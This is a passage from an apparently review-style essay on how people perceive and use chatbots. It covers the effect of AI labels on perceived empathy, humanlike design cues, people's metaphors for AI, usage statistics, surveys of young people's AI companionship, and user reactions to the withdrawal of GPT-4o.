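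Other experiments have measured the effect of the label alone. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, with 1,050 people, advice labelled as human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy and 0.28 higher for reliability than advice labelled as AI. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

The label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability by almost the same amount, so it may simply make people think less of the source. Another possible explanation is that a sympathetic sentence is evidence that somebody took time over another's trouble only when it comes from a person, but that would not explain the drop in reliability.

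People rated medical advice labelled "human + AI" no higher than advice labelled as coming from AI alone, although Longoni and Cian had found that a human's final approval made an AI's choice of chocolate as acceptable as a human's. Readers of the medical advice may have had less idea what the human contributed. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reviews a study in which every reply came from an AI, but people rated the ones labelled as human more empathetic. The more they suspected that an AI had edited a "human" reply, the lower they rated it.

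How much an AI label affects ratings depends on whether the raters received the replies themselves. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments in which 556 people read replies written to someone else. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. The paper also reviews an earlier experiment that measured how heard people felt after receiving a reply. AI replies made people feel more heard when the labels did not identify them as AI, but people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

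In most of this research, the experimenter decides whether a person or a machine replies. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* instead let people pick for themselves, and found what its title states. The finding resembles the gap between bystanders and decision-makers, and a company or health service therefore cannot tell from high ratings of a chatbot's sympathy whether people will turn to it. Most people have years of experience of being comforted by humans and far less of being comforted by machines, so some of their choice may be a guess. Letting people receive both and then choose again would show how much of the preference remains.

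People who do talk to a machine about their feelings may still benefit. In another experiment reviewed in the paper on third-party evaluators, people disclosed their emotions in a 25-minute conversation, and the emotional and relational benefits were the same whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from putting a feeling into words. A single conversation is weak evidence about regular use of a companion app, where people may want a relationship as well as relief.

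### Humanlike or plain

Even when people know they are dealing with AI, its designers can choose whether it looks like a search engine or talks like a shop assistant. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026) tested how much this choice affects what people take the system to be in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*. They asked 345 people from an online MBA programme to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. Everyone saw the same products, either as a page of search results, an AI-written summary, or a dialogue with a chatbot. Participants then ticked any roles that fitted the system, such as "tool", "assistant" or "advisor".

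Liu, Ma and Yao clustered the answers into three groups. One group saw AI mainly as a tool, another saw it as an assistant, and the third saw it as both an assistant and an adviser.

| What participants saw | Mainly a tool | Assistant | Adviser and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| AI summary | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Chatbot dialogue | 21% | 48% | 31% |

Changing only the format of the information thus more than halved the share of people who saw mainly a tool. But people did not regard "tool" and "assistant" as opposites, since 78 per cent of the assistant group also ticked "tool". They may have meant a tool that can take instructions in words. The researchers had written the dialogue in advance, so participants did not have to address the chatbot, and the experiment cannot show whether those who saw an adviser would have spoken to it more politely.

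A more humanlike presentation can strengthen the sense of a social partner even when the AI is clearly labeled. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about sleep and health, with an artificial presenter and a clear notice that AI had generated it. The video paused at certain points so viewers could choose a response. In one of the two versions, the presenter looked more realistic, gestured more and spoke more personally. The advice, disclaimer and AI notice were the same in both.

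Viewers of the more humanlike version of the video had a stronger sense that somebody was present. People who felt this tended to find the presenter more credible, and those who found the presenter credible tended to trust the information more. With these links accounted for, the version people watched had no significant further effect on trust.

The evidence for the effect on presence is sound because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions. The evidence for the rest of the chain is weaker, because viewers gave all their ratings in one sitting, and those who enjoyed the video may have rated everything higher. Huo and colleagues also changed the face, gestures, wording and length of the video together. They accept that they cannot say which mattered, so their result does not show whether a text chatbot should sound warm or plain.

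Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index with an algorithm's help, and described stock prices as a matter of either objective indicators or feelings and intuition. To vary humanlikeness, they had some participants read that algorithms can now create art and music and understand emotions. Among those who had not read this, reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 when the task seemed objective and 0.22 when it seemed subjective. Among those who had read it, reliance was 0.40 and 0.36.

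The algorithm in this experiment seemed able to do more of what people do, but it did not speak more warmly or call itself "I". That suggests a distinction between humanlike ability, which may lead people to trust a machine with subjective tasks, and a humanlike manner, which may make it feel more present. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 287 results from over 119,000 people, lists capability and humanlikeness as separate influences on whether people accept AI. A chatbot could have either one without the other, and a user with a tax question might want a very capable one with little humanlike manner.

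The writers who worked with an AI's moving cursor said they wanted a tool, yet some found the cursor helpful. People who ask for a plain machine may partly want one that is predictable and stays out of the way, and a humanlike cue can help with that if it carries useful information.

### Tact and very capable models

A conjecture from 2026 is that people who use very capable models find tact and humility wasteful. This is somewhat plausible. A reader who wants to know why a program crashed has to get through a compliment on the code before reaching the fault, and "I may be mistaken" adds very little information if the model is nearly always right. In the desert survival experiment, students noticed when a supposed program was blunt but did not push back as they did against a blunt human, so a machine may need less tact to avoid conflict.

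Humility can be useful, though, if the model expresses doubt where it is more likely to be wrong. A lawyer can then save time by checking only the citations marked as doubtful. Tact may matter most when the subject is the user's own work. People who barely react when a program orders them to move a flashlight up a list might still mind being told that their novel is dull.

The idea is still a conjecture, because the experiments described so far did not vary a model's capability and manner separately. Comparing complaints from people who pay for the best models with complaints from other users would not settle it, since people who choose the best models may have been impatient to begin with.

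A proper test of the conjecture would randomly assign users to a stronger or a weaker model and vary tact and humility independently, while keeping the substance and length of the answers the same. Without the control for length, people who seem to dislike courtesy might only dislike the extra words. Researchers would then record which style people chose to keep after several weeks, how long their work took, and how many of the model's errors they caught. If the conjecture is right, dislike of tact and humility should grow with the model's capability. If users of the weaker model disliked them just as much, capability would not be the reason.

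The test should also include two kinds of hedge, one placed on the answers most likely to be wrong and one placed at random. Users who reject only the random hedges accept hedges that help them spot likely errors. Some participants should believe that the same messages come from a human expert. If they find an expert's tact equally wasteful, the preference applies to competent help in general and has little to do with machines.

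### Expectations by task, stakes and purpose

People are most likely to expect a machine to be purely transactional when they can check the result, the result does not depend on who they are, and a mistake would do little harm. The table extends this to other cases. Its entries on manner are mostly inferences, because most of the experiments varied who did a task rather than how the machine talked.

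| Task | Stakes | Purpose | What people tend to want | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, forecasting, looking up facts | Usually low | A correct answer | A capable machine, with little social manner | Fairly strong on reliance; thin on manner |
| Choosing a practical product | Low to moderate | Something that works | AI advice, unless they have unusual needs | Fairly strong, but much of it predates chatbots |
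| Choosing something for pleasure | Low | Enjoyment | A human's advice, or AI with a human's approval | Mixed; a 2025 study found no human advantage |
| Hiring or evaluating a worker | High for the worker | A judgement of a person | A human who sees what numbers miss | Large effects in 2016; thin for current AI |
| Medical and legal decisions | High | A safe or just outcome | A human, or at least personal attention | Mostly imagined cases; thin on stakes alone |
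| Emotional support | Personal | To feel understood | Warm words, and a human if they can choose | Fairly strong on ratings; thin on long-term use |
| Expert work with a very capable model | Varies | Fast, reliable help | Possibly less tact and humility | Conjecture |

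## What people call today's chatbots and what they use them for

Most experiments on what people want from a machine asked them to imagine a decision or judge a piece of work. Evidence from ordinary life comes from researchers who have asked people what AI is like, companies that have counted what their users type, and pollsters who have asked young people whether they use chatbots for company.

### Metaphors for AI

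Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works, and to give a reason. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with about a thousand new people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. The final set contained 11,790 metaphors.

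Software grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged those groups by hand into twenty. These are the six largest and two smaller ones that grew.

| What people compared AI to | Share of metaphors | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | Not significant |
| A brain | 10% | Not significant |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
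| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A robot | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |

Comparisons with an assistant, a teacher or a friend became more common, but over the whole period they made up only about 13 per cent of the metaphors. Comparisons with a tool, a search engine or a computer made up about 26 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for how human it made AI sound. They replaced "AI" with a gap in sentences such as "AI is a teacher" and used a language model to estimate the probability that the missing word was "he" or "she" and the probability that it was "it". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and a metaphor counts as humanlike if its score is above zero. To score warmth and competence, they used 6,180 words that earlier research had linked to high or low levels of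 each quality. They scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 on each quality by whether its meaning was closer to the words for high levels or the words for low levels.

Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while average competence fell by 8 per cent. The direction of these changes is easier to trust than their size, because on a scale that runs through zero a small change can be a large percentage. A rise from 0.05 to 0.07, for example, is a 40 per cent increase. With only twelve monthly averages, a correlation with time has to exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlations for warmth (0.62) and competence (−0.60) are just above that threshold, and the correlation for human likeness is stronger, at 0.80.

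Some individual scores are also odd. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and a comparison with a friend who can't get up and leave scored as cold. Such errors matter less in a monthly average of a thousand answers, unless the way people write also changed.

Average competence could have fallen because people changed the metaphors they used, even if nobody thought AI was getting worse. Comparisons with computers and search engines, which score especially high for competence, became rarer. People moved towards metaphors such as a friend, which scores high for warmth but only middling for competence.

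The researchers asked how AI works, not how people relate to it, so the friendlier metaphors are limited evidence about relationships. One participant wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", which describes its knowledge and could equally apply to an encyclopedia. Another compared it to a personal assistant to whom one can delegate tasks. People's dealings with assistants are largely transactional, so someone who stops calling AI a computer and starts calling it an assistant has chosen a more social metaphor but may still only be giving it orders.

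The survey sampled different people each month, so it cannot show that anybody changed their mind. It also ended in August 2024, before many of today's users had started using chatbots and long before the current models came out.

### What people type

Usage records show what people do with chatbots. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Nobody read the messages; a language model assigned each one to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

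About 77 per cent of use was for practical guidance, writing or looking up information. By mid-2025, practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, accounted for about 29 per cent of messages, and the other two for about 24 per cent each. Over the whole sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role play 0.4 per cent.

Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 analysis by Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from online forums and articles, where people are more likely to write about an unusual conversation than about a request to shorten an email. The ChatGPT sample is therefore far better evidence of typical use.

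People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9 per cent would be around 50 million. Because the researchers took one message from each conversation, a long conversation about a break-up counts about as much as a single question about pimples. If personal conversations run longer than others, they take up more than 1.9 per cent of people's time with ChatGPT.

The researchers also sorted the messages by what the user wanted. Users sought information or advice in 49 per cent of messages ("asking"), requested a piece of work in 40 per cent ("doing"), and did neither in 11 per cent ("expressing"). The share of expressing messages grew from just under 8 per cent in July 2024 to 13.8 per cent in late June 2025.

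Relationships, reflection and role play made up only 2.4 per cent of all messages, so they can account for at most about a fifth of the "expressing" messages, those that asked for nothing. The rest must have been greetings, or remarks made in the middle of something else. Even among messages related to paid work, 9 per cent were expressing. These would include a programmer's "thank you" as well as complaints such as "that's not what I meant".

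The study's measure of satisfaction has the same difficulty. It used a language model to classify whether users were satisfied, based on their next message. In conversations classed as self-expression, which include greetings and chat, satisfied responses outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one, compared with 2.7 to one in technical help. People may have liked the answers more in those conversations, but people who are chatting may also be more likely to say something nice, and people with a broken program may write back only to report that it is still broken.

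The order of the main uses is the same in OpenAI's more recent figures. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, practical guidance, writing and information are still the top uses. Its main figure shows that people are more than twice as likely to ask for a piece of work in their jobs as outside them. This is a comparison between settings, so it doesn't show that people have moved from questions to tasks, as the title suggests. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. Messages outside work are not necessarily about personal matters, since they can include requests for recipes.

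OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, still divides use into asking, doing and expressing. It covers only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts or the programming agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

Usage data from another chatbot show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for "affective" conversations, in which people used its chatbot Claude for coaching, counselling, companionship, roleplay or relationship advice. These made up 2.9 per cent of conversations, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. *Claude for Affective Use*, a summary of the study, reports a sample of more than 4.5 million conversations and puts romantic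 or sexual roleplay below 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic's 2.9 per cent and OpenAI's 1.9 per cent measure different things. Anthropic's study counts coaching as affective, while OpenAI's would probably class much of it as practical guidance. The two chatbots also attract different users. Chatterji and colleagues cite research in which a third of work-related conversations with Claude concerned programming, compared with 4.2 per cent of all ChatGPT messages. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the public sees emotional use of their products, and outsiders cannot check private conversations. Still, despite their different users and definitions, both companies found that a few per cent of use is openly personal.

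### A third of young people

Surveys seem to contradict the records. In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

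As with politeness, the survey measures the share of people and the records measure the share of messages, so their figures can differ widely and both be right. Suppose that a hundred people each send a chatbot a hundred messages a month, and that 33 of them send five of those messages for company. All the other messages are practical. A survey would find that 33 per cent of people use the chatbot as a companion, while the records would show that 165 of the 10,000 messages, or 1.65 per cent, were for company.

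The sources also differ in the people, products and dates they cover. The ChatGPT study excluded anyone who gave their age as under 18, while Gallup's respondents were as young as 15. Neither company's records include Replika, Character.AI or other apps that people choose for company or role play. Gallup did its survey in 2026, and most of the detailed figures from the records are at least a year older.

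Finally, survey respondents decide for themselves what a word means. Gault writes at one point that a third of them "had an AI companion" and at another that a third had used AI as one. Someone who once talked to ChatGPT out of boredom might agree with the second description but not the first. "Advice" is just as broad. It could be about which laptop to buy or whether to leave a boyfriend, and the 68 per cent figure does not separate the two.

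Two other surveys make it unlikely that Gallup's figure is a fluke. In a survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, more than a third of young people in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of US children and teenagers in which most said they turn to chatbots for homework and also when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Many young users therefore use chatbots both as tools and as companions.

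In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people with AI companions were more likely to give the companionship a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of the Australians in this group gave a high rating, compared with 12 per cent of the Poles. Gallup cautions against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, because young people may expect different things of each.

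### The topic and the manner

*What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, concludes from the low share of personal messages that most users treat ChatGPT as "a tool, not a friend". The records do not support this because they show what people talk about, and people can make practical requests in a social way.

In the desert survival experiment, for example, students wrote far more sociably when they thought their partner was a person, but a classifier that sorted the conversations by topic would have put them all in the same practical category.

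Chatbot use can vary just as much within a topic. One person might type "shorten this", while another asks whether an email to a sister she has not spoken to since a funeral sounds cold, and thanks the chatbot. Both messages are about writing, and each gets one label. If that label is for editing text, the statistics leave out the second person's relationship with her sister.

"Friend" is also the wrong comparison, since people are polite to ticket clerks without being friends with them. About a tenth of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching, which is what the Stanford computer provided in the politeness experiment. The topic of that computer's lesson could not have shown whether people were polite to it.

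Personal messages also don't prove that someone treats a chatbot as a social actor. Somebody who writes about a divorce every night may be using the chatbot as a diary that replies. Fabes and colleagues cite research on Replika in which some users treated the relationship as a game, others used it for self-reflection, and others felt a meaningful bond. All three groups would add to the share of personal messages, though those who used it for self-reflection were arguably using a tool.

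To learn how many people treat chatbots socially, researchers would have to label how each message is written as well as its topic. Šekrst and Karlić's count of politeness markers is a start. The share they found for 2025 was several times the share of personal messages in the ChatGPT study, but the two figures describe different groups of users.

### From tool to social partner

Fabes and colleagues propose a framework to map why users respond to chatbots so differently. It borrows from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's account of how a child develops within a family, a neighbourhood and a culture. The user and the chatbot are at the centre, surrounded by the immediate setting (text or voice, alone or with others), the links between home, work and school, the chatbot company's decisions, the wider culture, and time.

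The framework is useful as a list of what a study should measure. It does not show which influence is strongest, and almost any difference between users would fit somewhere in it. Fabes and colleagues collected no new data, and their evidence on particular influences comes from earlier studies of varying strength.

Some of the better evidence is about voice. In a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to Fabes and colleagues, the mode and the type of conversation both influenced how emotionally dependent people became. Because people were assigned at random, the mode itself probably had an effect. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or felt more drawn to it, also became more dependent.

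*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Araujo in which a chatbot either had a human name, "Jamie", and wrote informally, or had a machine-like name and wrote formally. People felt more strongly that "Jamie" was a social presence, but because the name and the style changed together, either could have caused the difference.

Borges and Gill argue that whether a chatbot seems like somebody depends less on what happens inside the chat window than on its place in a person's life. They list six markers that create this impression: a name, a picture, an entry among the user's contacts, a personality, a place in group chats with the user's friends, and memory that lasts between conversations. Their main case is Liv, an assistant that Borges built on Anthropic's Claude, with a personality based on Borges's own messages and humour. Liv had a phone number,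 booked a restaurant by phone and took part in WhatsApp groups. "She's a tool, I keep telling myself", Borges writes. "She doesn't feel like one."

In one group, a friend asked Liv why it had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. Borges and Gill think she was hurt, as she would have been if a human member had ignored the photograph. She may have been, but she may also have been teasing, or reminding the humans in the group to admire the baby.

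The evidence for the six markers is Borges's two months of experience with Liv, the assistant he built, and twelve interviews with people who met it, most or all of them in groups of his friends. Borges had good reason to grow fond of something he had made. Borges and Gill claim that the markers work whatever the model can do, but Liv could also check a calendar and handle a misheard name on the phone, which most chat windows could not. Testing the claim would require giving many people the same assistant with and without each marker, which Borges and Gill leave for later.

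Their account offers one explanation of why Dutch students in 2022 were not polite to a desktop computer. They suggest that people now need stronger signs than a plain text box provides before they respond socially.

Memory and personalisation probably work together, since a chatbot can only adapt to someone if it retains something about them. Whether memory makes a chatbot more of a social partner may depend on what it remembers. A chatbot that asks how an interview went gives its user a reason to tell it about the next one, but people don't confide in an accounting program because it remembers last year's figures. The studies reviewed by Fabes and colleagues and by Borges and Gill do not separate the effects of memory from those of other features.

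In a study of Replika users that Fabes and colleagues cite, people came to trust the chatbot more and told it more about themselves over time. Another study found that frequent users of chatbots were more attached to them, but the researchers questioned people only once, so attachment may have led to the frequent use.

Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, asked 20 people to keep a diary for seven days while using Social.AI, an app where every follower is an AI and replies to whatever the user posts. Participants expected the followers to behave socially, and at first the followers met some of those expectations. Enthusiasm faded within the week, and many participants felt let down and tired because the replies were alike, the connections shallow and the flattery excessive. Novelty may explain part of the early interest, but the complaints were about poor company, so participants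 were judging the followers by social standards.

### Loneliness and other differences between users

People who treat a chatbot as a companion tend to be lonelier. Fabes and colleagues cite research in which lonelier people attributed more human traits to chatbots, trusted them more and felt closer to them. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, and those with friends they knew only online were more likely to use it for company.

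Epley's theory of anthropomorphism would predict that lonely people turn to AI, but Gallup says it cannot tell from its data whether they do, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person and a third had used AI as a companion, so most of those who had used AI this way must also have had such a friendship.

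In the metaphor study, older people's metaphors for AI were more humanlike overall, and participants over 38 compared AI to a friend more often than younger ones did. This resembles the preprint's finding that people in their forties still responded socially to computers while those under 30 did not. These results don't contradict the Gallup survey, because young people may talk to a chatbot for company and still answer "a search engine" when asked how AI works. That answer was more common among those aged 18 to 37.

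Women and non-binary people gave more humanlike metaphors than men, but their metaphors implied less warmth and competence. People can therefore see a machine as humanlike without liking it, as with "thief", one of the twenty groups of metaphors. Among American teenagers, the Digital Wellness Lab (2026) found that 46 per cent of boys and 33 per cent of girls saw chatbots as a potential friend. Boys were also more likely to use chatbots daily (42 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of girls), so their greater openness to friendship may come from familiarity.

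Cheng and colleagues found that people's metaphors for AI were related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of use accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust between people, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. Warmth predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did. But participants gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, so writing "a wise old friend" may have led them to answer more trustingly.

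### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A company can change or remove a chatbot that people have grown used to. Fabes and colleagues list this, along with new prices and content rules, among the influences that users cannot control and often do not notice. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. Borges and Gill write that thousands of users mourned GPT-4o for its personality rather than for what it could do.

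GPT-4o had no face or history as a character, and it came in an ordinary assistant that people mostly used for practical tasks. Some users still grieved for it, which is evidence that a general chatbot can become a social partner without being designed as a companion. This fits research on Replika, cited by Yu and colleagues, in which users felt closer to their AI companion than to their closest human friends and grieved when they lost it.

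Grief alone does not settle whether these users treated GPT-4o as a social actor, since people also miss a favourite pen when a shop stops selling it. Some protesters may have missed a writing style that suited their work, which is a complaint about a tool. The protest was also small. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so even ten thousand protesters would have been one in 70,000. Others may have minded without posting, and we can't tell from the hashtag how many did.

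OpenAI's records could show more than the hashtag does. The company could look at users who had talked to GPT-4o only about code, recipes and emails, and count how many complained about losing its personality or wrote to the new model as if to a stranger. If many did, they had some kind of social relationship with GPT-4o even though all their messages counted as practical.
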